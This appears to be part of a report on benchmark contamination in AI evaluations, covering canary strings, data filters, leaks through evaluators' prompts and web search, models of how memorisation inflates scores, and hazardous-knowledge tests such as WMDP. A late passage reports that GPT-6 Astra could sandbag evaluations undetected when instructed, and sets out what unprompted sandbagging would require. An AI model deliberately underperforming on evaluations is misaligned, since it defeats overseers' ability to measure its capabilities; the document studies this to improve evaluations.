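*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all reproduced canary strings, as did Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 more recently. Google filters by searching for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canaries. The post calls this the weaker method because it misses benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to list. It may also miss a page where experts debate the answer to one question, or a blog post containing a model's reasoning about it.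 A Google employee replied in the comments that the method is the stronger one and should catch such pages, because it works whether or not a canary is present. The employee and the post's author both thought it would be better to use the two methods together.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a more puzzling case, because Anthropic did filter on canary strings. A document may have got past the filter, but we can't tell from the string alone which one it was or whether it contained any test items, since people also print canaries in articles about evaluation.

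A canary can also help trace a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts the same string in its public files and in every item of an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the paper concludes that the unpublished set has leaked. But developers would find it hard to prove that they never had access to files on the open web. Using a different string for each set would make it easier to tell which one a model had seen.

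To find the string in a model's output, the *AgentFairBench* designers look first for an exact match and then for near matches. They slide a window of the string's length along the output and calculate

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

The string has 28 characters, so one wrong character gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or 0.96. But its first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed those 22 and got every other character wrong would still reach 0.79, so a useful threshold has to be higher. A fully random string would avoid this problem.

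### Filters that search for the text

Anthropic used two further filters for Claude Opus 4.5. One removed any document with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, which works well for copies of multiple-choice exams. The other, for longer material, checked every sequence of 20 consecutive tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads) and removed documents in which more than 40% of these sequences overlapped with a test.

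Light rewording is enough to get past such a filter. A problem of 100 tokens contains 81 sequences of 20 tokens. Changing one token in the middle alters the 20 sequences that include it, and changing three tokens, spaced 20 apart, alters 60, leaving 21 of the 81 (26%) intact. If the filter measures overlap as a share of the problem's own sequences, a copy with three words changed would pass.

Anthropic tried to remove material about AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, from its training data, but reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by other models remained. One problem asked Claude Opus 4.5 to find a probability as a fraction and add the numerator and denominator. Its working led to 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and warned that the model's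 score of 92.8% on the 2025 competition might be inflated. It repeated the warning in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.8%. Anthropic also suggests adding canary strings to the answers that models write, not only to the tests, because people publish those answers too.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for items that had the same meaning as a test question but different wording. They converted test items and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and had a language model judge whether the closest matches were the same problem. They found at least one equivalent for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming, although they searched only 1% of the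 pre-training data, plus all the data from later training. They found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries.

The CodeForces figure relies on the language model's judgement. An equivalent problem also may not have come from the test, because programmers often write the same exercise independently. A model may therefore have seen the test's problems in other words even if nobody leaked them. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on such equivalents raises scores. A developer can't easily filter them out, because that would remove a lot of ordinary programming material, but an evaluator can try to write problems that don't resemble common exercises.

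### The evaluator's own prompts

To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions to those servers. If the company keeps the questions and trains on them, even an unpublished test can reach the company's next model. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) call this indirect data leaking and estimate how much of it could have happened in the first year after ChatGPT's launch.

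At that time OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but it said it did not train on prompts sent through its API, the interface for software. Balloccu and colleagues found 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 90 of them (42%) used the website. Between them, these researchers submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Most did so before the API opened in March 2023, but some were still using the website that September, often because it was free.

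The figure of 4.7 million samples is a rough estimate. Where a paper did not say how many samples it used and its authors didn't reply, the researchers assumed it had used the whole dataset. When several papers used the same dataset, the researchers counted only the largest share, which lowers the estimate. About 5.6% of the samples came from material that benchmark designers had explicitly set aside for testing or development, and most of the rest came from datasets without such a division. The study does not show that OpenAI trained on any of these samples, only that its terms allowed it to.

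Prompts are harder to filter than web pages, because evaluators shorten or alter the questions and surround them with instructions. Those instructions explain how to do the task, which also makes the prompts more useful as training material. Some of the researchers had included the correct answers, either as examples or because they were asking ChatGPT to grade another system's work. Any evaluation that uses a hosted model as its grader carries the same risk, because the evaluator has to send the grader the answer key. If the grader and the model under test belong to different companies, both companies receive the questions.

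Companies still train on some conversations. Anthropic states that its training data for Claude Opus 4.6 included data from users who had opted in, so an evaluator using an ordinary account should check that setting before asking the first question. For formal evaluations, companies make separate arrangements. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long relied on contracts and on "zero-logging protocols", under which the company stores no prompts. In both cases the evaluator has to trust the company, because nobody outside it can see what its servers store.

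The pilot they announced in August 2026 replaces some of this trust with a technical check. Google's model receives the evaluator's questions inside a protected area of the hardware. Cryptography lets the evaluator confirm that Google can't see the questions, and lets Google confirm that the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmark organisation MLCommons, are trying this on a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential tests. The setup protects the questions only on their way into the model. If an agent under test also searches the web, its search terms, which may contain much of the question, leave the protected area.

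### Training on public items and lookalikes

Developers also deliberately train on test items. This can be legitimate, since many benchmarks have a public part for training and a separate part for scoring, but someone may confuse the two.

Anthropic corrected such a confusion in November 2025. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the model sees two or three pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The first version of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, and its chart showed scores on the public test puzzles. Anthropic then explained that it had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a selection from both. It replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the web and on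 which Anthropic had not trained. The model scored 80.0% on that set.

The correction removes the risk that memorised answers raised the model's score, but the model had still practised on other puzzles of the same kind. Participants in Fehringer's study of spatial thinking also improved with practice, although they never saw the same item twice. So 80.0% is fair evidence of how well the model solves ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar patterns in general, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the newer ARC-AGI-2, which it had no specific training on. That test is also harder, so practice can't explain the whole gap.

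The puzzles are accurately called "semi-private" because the foundation sends them to the developer's servers whenever it tests a hosted model. Their secrecy then depends on what the developer has agreed to do with prompts.

Training on a test can also happen by accident. The developers of Olmo 3 listed ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, among the tests they would use to evaluate it. In the last stage of its training, the model attempted problems and got a reward for correct answers. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, with their solutions, in the data for this stage. For the larger puzzles, the share was 70% or more. The developers had tried to remove test items from their data, so their checks either missed the copies or didn't cover the dataset that contained them.

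Outsiders could discover this only because Olmo 3's training data are public. The developers of most leading models don't publish theirs, so an evaluator has to ask them which tests, and which parts of those tests, they have trained on. The answer should cover every stage of training, since a developer that filters its web text carefully may still buy or generate a set of exercises that contains test items. This is a particular concern for cyber evaluations because public hacking exercises are well suited to teaching a model to find and repair flaws.

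### Searching during the run

An agent that can search the web may find the answers to a test while taking it, even if its training data didn't include the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark itself, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they had found it.

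When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the whole score would fall by about half a point, since about 3% of the questions were affected. That is less than the random variation in many evaluations. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on which leading models compete closely, one point can change the ranking. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face was not the only source of leaks.

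Older tests seem to leak more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports stronger signs of leakage for MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions, than for newer benchmarks. People have had years to copy these questions to exam-preparation sites and forums. But newer tests have also leaked, partly through research papers about language models, so an evaluator can't assume that a recent test is safe to run with web access.

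Evaluators can block sites that contain the answers in advance, look for leaks afterwards, or do both. When Claude Opus 4.5 took Humanity's Last Exam with web access, Anthropic searched the records of its correct answers for visits to known answer sites and for the words "last exam", and had another model look for anything else suspicious. Staff read the flagged records and counted the confirmed cases as wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also blocked a list of sites beforehand, but a better detection method later found three missed cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

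The best-documented case is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic applied an improved detection method to its results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found questions that the models had answered using leaked material. It corrected two scores for each model, one from a single agent and one from a group of agents with a coordinating agent dividing the work among them. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 are in that model's own system card.

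| Model and set-up | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Counted them as wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran the questions without the leaks; 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Counted them as wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Reran the questions without the leaks; 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

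For Opus 4.6, the 11 leaked questions were less than 1% of the test. If Anthropic had counted them all as wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points, to 85.94%. Rerunning them lowered it by only 0.24 points, because the model could answer eight of the 11 without the leak. Counting a leaked answer as wrong assumes the model needed the leak, which was untrue for most of these questions. This error matters more in a dangerous-capability evaluation than on a leaderboard, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

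Rerunning is the better method, but it isn't exact. Each of the eleven questions got only one new attempt. A score of 8 correct has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 94%, so the difference between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could easily be luck. The rerun also blocked only the leaks that Anthropic knew about.

A list of blocked sites goes out of date as soon as someone posts the questions somewhere new. If an evaluator reruns BrowseComp a year later with the same list, the model will be searching a different web. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test, solves this by replacing the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that people have checked, so every model searches the same material no matter when it is tested. This makes the test less realistic, because finding a fact among 100,000 documents is easier than finding it on the whole web. An evaluator who wants to know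 what an agent can do with the live web still has to test it there.

### Traces of earlier runs

Some agents can save notes outside their context and read them later, which helps with tasks too long to fit in the context. Anthropic reports that adding this ability raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 67.6% to 72.9% in single runs. If an evaluator doesn't delete the notes after each attempt, the agent can also use them in the next one. For example, an agent that mapped a simulated company network in its first attempt can start the second with that map and perhaps a password.

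Sharing notes between attempts would distort pass@k, the score that allows several attempts per task, because the attempts would no longer be independent. Ten tries would be closer to one long attempt. A real attacker could let an agent keep its notes, so this may be reasonable to measure, but the evaluator should decide on it beforehand and report that the attempts shared notes.

The test environment can also carry traces from one run to the next. If two runs use the same simulated network, the first may leave behind a file, an open connection or a changed password that could help the next agent. The first agent may also crash a service, which can block a route that would otherwise have worked and make the second score too low. The remedy is to give every run its own clean copy of the network. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it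 ran each task 15 times, each time in a separate container.

Evaluators can't reset the open web. Some websites automatically create a page for every phrase that visitors search for, and search engines may then list those pages. An agent working on a test question often types parts of it into a search box, along with its guesses. A later agent that finds the resulting pages can learn that others searched for the same thing and what they thought the answer was. Those guesses could help or mislead it, depending on whether they are right. Such pages also appear on sites that nobody would think to block, so evaluators have to check the records of each run for them or restrict agents' searches to a fixed collection of documents.

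## How far exposure moves a score

Exposure raises a score only when the model would otherwise have failed an item and now remembers enough to pass it. Let c be the unaided pass rate, the share of items that the model would pass if it had seen none of them. Let e be the share of items it has seen, and r the chance that recall rescues a seen item that the model would otherwise fail. The score is then

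S = c + e·r·(1 − c)

Suppose a model would pass 30% of a test unaided, has seen 40% of the items, and can use recall to pass half of the seen items it would otherwise have failed. It would score 44% (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70). If the developer had committed to act at 40%, the model would cross that threshold with no gain in ability. The same exposure would add only two points for a model that passes 90% unaided, and 20 points for one that passes none of the items unaided.

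### Recovering the unaided pass rate

Nobody can work out c from S alone. A score of 44% fits a model that has seen nothing and passes 44% unaided. It also fits one that can do none of the tasks but has seen every item and recalls 44% of them. An evaluator who knows e and r can rearrange the formula:

c = (S − e·r) / (1 − e·r)

The evaluator can estimate e by searching the training data. To estimate r, the evaluator needs to know how the model would have done without the exposure. The cleanest way is to train a second copy without the test items, but few developers will do this for a large model. Scoring seen and unseen items separately avoids training another model. In the example, the model passes 65% of the seen items and 30% of the unseen ones, so c is 30%.

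That only works if the seen items are as hard as the unseen ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated what happens when the difficulty differs. They used two language models with 8 billion parameters each, identical except that one had trained on test items. They drew 500-question samples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, so that the model trained on test items had seen 30% of each sample many times. They then compared the two models' scores.

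| Leaked questions | Typical error with no correction, in points | After giving less weight to questions that look memorised | After also estimating how the model would have done on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

If 30% of the questions have leaked, recall can add at most 30 points. When the hard questions leaked, the score rose by nearly that much because the model would otherwise have failed almost all of them. Removing them didn't help much, since the remaining questions made an easier test. When the easy questions leaked, the model would have passed them anyway, so the raw score was almost right and both corrections made it less accurate. An evaluator therefore needs to know which questions leaked as well as how many.

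The corrections rely on "spiking", in which a developer trains on a few test items at known rates to learn what memorisation looks like in that model. Ten items were enough to calibrate the simpler correction. But the developer has to add the items before or during training, and Wei and colleagues tested only word-for-word copies.

### Copies in the training data

The value of r depends heavily on how often the model has seen an item. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research on the Chinchilla model found makes the best use of computing power.

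| Parameters | Correct on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

With four copies, the formula's r was about 10% in the smallest model and 32% in the largest. With twelve copies, it was 25% and 63%.

Even one copy can raise a score. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the paired models that the correction study later used, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of text. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the inserted tests. The models mostly did no better on unseen items from those tests, and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, they did worse. This supports using unseen items to estimate c, at least when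 the exposure is to exact copies in pre-training.

### Dilution and forgetting

The advantage fades as a model trains on more new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, it gained 18 points on questions it had seen 12 times. At fifteen times the Chinchilla amount, they could no longer detect a gain. In another run, they inserted all the copies during one early stretch of training, then continued with new text. After training on a further five times the Chinchilla amount, the model had lost its advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times.

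They then inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into a late stretch of training for a larger model, OLMo-7B. Scores rose by 17 points on average. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. This forgetting required new text. A small model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens kept part of its advantage.

Earlier experiments had found that scores rise with the number of copies of a test in the training data, but heavily trained models seemed unaffected. To explain this, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Contamination Paradox* that a model memorises a test if it has enough parameters to store it and if doing so noticeably reduces its average error across its training text. The second condition depends on the dose, the test's share of the training data, so the same number of copies matters less in a larger dataset.

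The same number of copies of a test can make up a much larger share of the training data in an experiment than in a commercial model. MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, has 5,000 test problems, which come to about 1.4 million tokens with their solutions. For a model with 344 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 100 copies of MATH make up about 2% of the training data. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so 100 copies would make up about 0.001%, and reaching 2% would take more than 200,000 copies.

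The effect of exposure also depends on when in training it happens. The Hubble models did not memorize test items that they saw only in the first quarter of training, and memorized items best when they saw them in the last quarter. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training, but agree that early exposure matters least. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, come after pre-training, so little later text dilutes what the model sees there. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's last training stage are therefore more worrying than the same puzzles would be in its early web text.

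Later training can also change the effect of an earlier leak. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test at the start of 25 billion tokens of extra pre-training for four small models. By the end of that pre-training, the score inflation had almost disappeared in some cases. The researchers then trained the models further on data that contained no test items. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones when fine-tuned, and turned more of the leak into ability that carried over to other problems when trained with reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim therefore recommend checking for contamination again after this further training.

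A model's score can fall while its ability improves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, fine-tuned models on MATH's separate training problems. This made the correct solutions to the test problems easier to predict for models that had seen the test fewer than ten times, but harder for models that had seen it more often. Yet fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 conditions on altered problems that no model had seen, so the heavily exposed models were learning some mathematics while they forgot the test.

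### Written answers and long tasks

A model can answer a multiple-choice item with very little recall, because a faint preference for the right option is enough. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the MATH benchmark because a model has to write out a solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, with a separate model for each number of copies of the test in the training data, from none to 3,162. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

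When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less. The models had only memorised the text of the solutions. But models of this size can hardly do competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show what a capable model would do with a partly memorised solution.

Longer solutions are harder to recite because every token is another chance to go wrong. If a model has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it will complete a 15-token solution 86% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, a model often becomes more certain as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues describe its error in predicting token t as

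error at token t ≈ E + A·t^(−α)

Here E is the error that remains however far the model is into the solution, A is the size of the part that shrinks, and α is how quickly it shrinks. The sum of these errors over the whole solution is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model recites it perfectly. If E is above zero, that chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is instead above 1, the total error levels off and the model can recite solutions of any length.

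More randomness in sampling also disrupts recitation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.56 made little difference. Raising it to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly exposed models but cut those of heavily exposed ones by a factor of up to 40. In the largest model, after 316 copies, raising it to 1 eliminated about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. A second run at a higher temperature could therefore give a much lower score on a memorised test even though the model's weights were unchanged.

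Exposure can raise scores on long agent tasks too. An agent attacking a network can't succeed by reciting a text, because the network responds to what the agent does, but the agent may need to remember only one fact. Suppose that a task has three routine steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and one hard step, finding the flaw, with a 5% chance. The model completes the whole task 2.6% of the time. If it has read where the flaw is, its success rate rises to 51%, which corresponds to an r of about 50% in the formula. Exposure would raise the score less on a task with several hard steps, unless the model had read an account of all of them.

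Models do remember solutions to longer tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a finding that leading models reproduce the reference solutions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. The finding does not show how many tasks the models would have failed if they had not remembered the solutions.

### Equivalent items in other words

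The formula treats every item as either seen or unseen. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded test problems and also tested how training on such problems affects a score. They split each of three benchmarks in half, had another model write worked answers, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or equivalent versions of one half. The detailed results are in an earlier version of their paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026).

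| Benchmark and training material | Before | Half it trained on | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries), exact copies | 66% | 88% | 87% | 28%, 28% |
| MuSR, equivalents | 66% | 86% | 86% | 28%, 29% |
| MBPP (short programs), exact copies | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55%, 49% |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46% | 55% | 54% | 55%, 67% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 37% | 48% | 43% | 50%, 50% |
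| ZebraLogic, reworded | 37% | 39% | 36% | 50%, 49% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, but not at all on a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. An evaluator who used the unseen half to estimate c would get 87% and conclude that recall had added almost nothing. That estimate would be right for MuSR questions but misleading about reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend checking a related benchmark too, since a gain on the target alone suggests that the model has learned the test's format and recurring patterns. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems also raised the score on a related programming benchmark by 12 points, so some of that training probably improved the broader ability.

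Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed 500 equivalents of MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, four for each question in one half of the test. Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on that half and 11.4 points higher on the other than a model fine-tuned only on ordinary examples. Two Qwen models showed similar gains. The researchers consider this amount of exposure realistic because they had found roughly four equivalents per 10,000 training examples for a typical MBPP problem. But MBPP consists of common programming exercises, and they found no equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's training data. This amount is realistic for a cyber test built from familiar exercises but probably too high for one built around an unusual network.

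In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, a model that saw paraphrases of MMLU questions during pre-training still failed to answer the originals. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Spiesberger and colleagues exposed models later in training, through fine-tuning, and used worked answers that show how to solve the problems. They also found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have equivalents, and the MMLU simulation showed that leaks of easy items inflate a score less than leaks of random items.

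Developers may also train on the type of task a test uses without including any test items or close equivalents. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as malpractice. A later version may score higher than its predecessor because its developer started training on that type of task.

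### What small models can show about large ones

The largest model in these controlled experiments had 9 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, but developers also train them on far more text, which weakens the effect of each copy. When Bordt and colleagues increased parameters and text together at the Chinchilla ratio, they found no steady trend in score inflation. Many current models are trained on more than ten times as much text as that ratio calls for, which makes forgetting more likely.

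Bordt and colleagues used weight decay to estimate forgetting in models too expensive to retrain. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, which weakens the traces of earlier steps. They estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data, but Llama 3 405B only the first 10%, so test questions in the other 90% could still raise its scores. They call this analysis heuristic, and they had to assume the weight decay setting for Llama 3. Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that contamination raised scores by up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another, whereas OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results overall.

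Small open models are useful for finding out which conditions make exposure worse, such as more copies, later exposure and less fresh text, but their numbers don't apply to leading models. The jump at around 100 copies of MATH was found in models of a particular size with a particular amount of training data, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that such thresholds may shift in larger models. Leading models can also combine partial recall with real skill, which models that fail nearly every problem unaided cannot do. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer to the AIME problem after reasoning that didn't lead to it, which shows that recall can still affect individual answers at that scale.

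### When exposure lowers a score

Exposure can also make a model look less capable. If a developer trains a model on the prompts of a known test of dangerous knowledge, the model may learn to refuse those prompts while keeping the knowledge. Let f be the chance that the model refuses a seen item. If recall plays no part,

S = c·(1 − e·f)

With c at 30%, e at 40% and f at 50%, the score falls to 24%. Someone who asked for the same information in different words might still get it.

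Refusals can also offset the effect of recall on a score. In the example at the start of this section, the model passed 65% of seen items and 30% of unseen ones. If it also refused 54% of the seen items, it would pass about 30% of them, and its total score would be about the same as that of a model with no exposure. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts would reveal this. An evaluator can also ask for a version of the model without refusal training.

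Developers face a similar problem when they test safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning earlier attempts to get round its models' refusals and by using new automated attacks. Astra might resist the old attacks only because it had learned to refuse them, so the new attacks are the better test of whether its resistance is general.

Exposure can also lower a score when the test's format is changed to get round memorisation. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions into the Hubble models' training data as multiple-choice items, then tested them as sentences with a blank to fill. The models did worse on these questions than on ones they had never seen, and accuracy fell further as the number of copies of a question rose. An evaluator who reformats a leaked test could therefore underestimate the model's ability.

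A model that recognises a test might also sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when instructed to do so. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to.

To sandbag unprompted, a model would have to recognise the test, have some reason to score low and avoid detection. Exposure helps with recognition, because a model that has read about a test may recognise it. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal sandbagging, because the model could score low every time. A better check would be to give the model the familiar test and a disguised version of equal difficulty, with no instruction to underperform, and see whether it does worse on the familiar one. Even then, equal scores would not rule out recall or sandbagging, because recall would raise the familiar score and sandbagging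 would lower it.

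## When a remembered answer counts as a dangerous capability

An evaluator testing whether a model holds hazardous knowledge may not care where the model learned it. The source matters a great deal when testing whether a model can find new software flaws, because a model that has read about a flaw doesn't need to find it. A rerun on an exposed model can therefore measure the same capability as the first run when the test is for knowledge, but a different capability when the test is for finding flaws.

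### Equal ability, equal chance of passing

Test theory has a formal condition for when scores from two groups measure the same thing. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, write it as

p(X | θ) = p(X | θ, g)

where X is the test score, θ (theta) is the ability and g is the group. Among people of equal ability, scores must have the same distribution in every group. For AI models, the groups are those that have seen an item and those that haven't, and at equal ability both must have the same chance of passing it.

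If θ is what a model can do unaided, exposure breaks the condition whenever the model passes an item only because it remembers the answer. The model in the earlier example passed 65% of seen items and 30% of unseen ones, though its unaided ability was the same for both. If θ is instead whether the model can state a certain fact, the condition still holds after a leak. A model that learned the fact from a leaked test can state it as well as one that learned it from a textbook, so the leak has raised θ itself.

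Studies of people differ on whether retesting changes what a test measures. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, found no measurement bias in the first scores of 941 candidates, but the second scores depended more on memory and no longer predicted the performance the test was meant to predict. *Measurement and structural invariance of cognitive ability tests after computer-based training* (2018) found that, among 15,752 applicants for pilot training, the structure of the scores was the same however much people had practised. Using new items doesn't guarantee that a test will keep measuring the same thing. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* used seven tests with different items of matched difficulty, and the items in its pattern puzzles still related to ability differently from one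 session to the next.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, apply the condition to language models. They measure the gap between a model's accuracy on the original questions and its accuracy on paraphrases, then subtract the gap for a clean model. Any remaining gap suggests that the model memorised the wording. This remaining gap averaged 18.7 percentage points in small models fine-tuned on the test questions and about −1 point in models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions. The subtraction matters because the paraphrases on one benchmark were harder than the originals, and even clean models did about 21 points worse on them.

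The original and paraphrased questions ranked 47 public models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but much less so for a developer comparing one model with a capability threshold. If exposure added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would not change, but some models could cross the threshold with no gain in ability. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect contamination that all models share equally.

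The evaluator has to define θ before anyone can check the condition, but benchmark designers often don't define what they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half had no definition, or a contested one, of the concept they were meant to measure, and slightly less than half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark's label is a poor substitute for a definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on two benchmarks for the same capability agreed no more closely than rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities. This may be because stronger models are better at most things, but a benchmark called "reasoning" could still be measuring much the same thing as one called "knowledge".

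Average scores can't show whether the condition is met either, because it applies to individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without item-level results, outsiders have little evidence for judging whether a score supports the claim based on it.

### Answer letters and hazardous facts

The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A model that has memorised that the answer to one question is C will get that question right, but the letter alone is of no use to someone planning an attack.

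Models can also pick the right option without using the question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that three models all correctly answered the same 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question text. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The models may have recognised the options from their training data, or the correct option may have looked different from the others.

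Such shortcuts don't explain most of a high score, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick a score of 86.4% on the biology questions. Even if the model answered all 405 guessable questions correctly, it must also have answered about 80% of the other 868 correctly.

Memorising a fact differs from memorising the letter of a multiple-choice answer because a user can ask the model for the fact. WMDP is meant to detect knowledge that a model could pass on, so recall is part of what it measures. If a developer accidentally trained a model on the questions and answers, the model may now know those facts, and its score would accurately reflect that. But the score would still overstate how much the model knows about the rest of the field.

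WMDP's questions are also deliberately safe to publish. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material and asked about knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of the dangerous kind. The score is informative because a model that knows the safe facts usually knows the dangerous ones too, but a model that has memorised the test may not. A remembered answer is therefore much more worrying on a private test with hazardous questions than on a public proxy like WMDP.

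Whether a remembered answer counts as a dangerous capability also depends on what the user could have found without the model. Li and colleagues note that part of the biology section covers knowledge an unskilled person can readily find online. O'Brien and colleagues filtered such biology out of their models' training data. The models lacked the knowledge but could use it when it appeared in their context, as it would after a web search. For an agent that can search, remembering a fact matters less than being able to apply it.

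Some biology tests therefore require more than recall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a new set of questions about what has gone wrong in real laboratory procedures. Twelve experts with PhDs answered 52 of them, and the 80th percentile of their scores was the threshold for models. Knowing the standard procedure helps, but the model also has to diagnose the fault. If the diagnoses leaked, a later model could pass by repeating them, and its score would no longer show that it can troubleshoot.

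### Known and unknown software flaws

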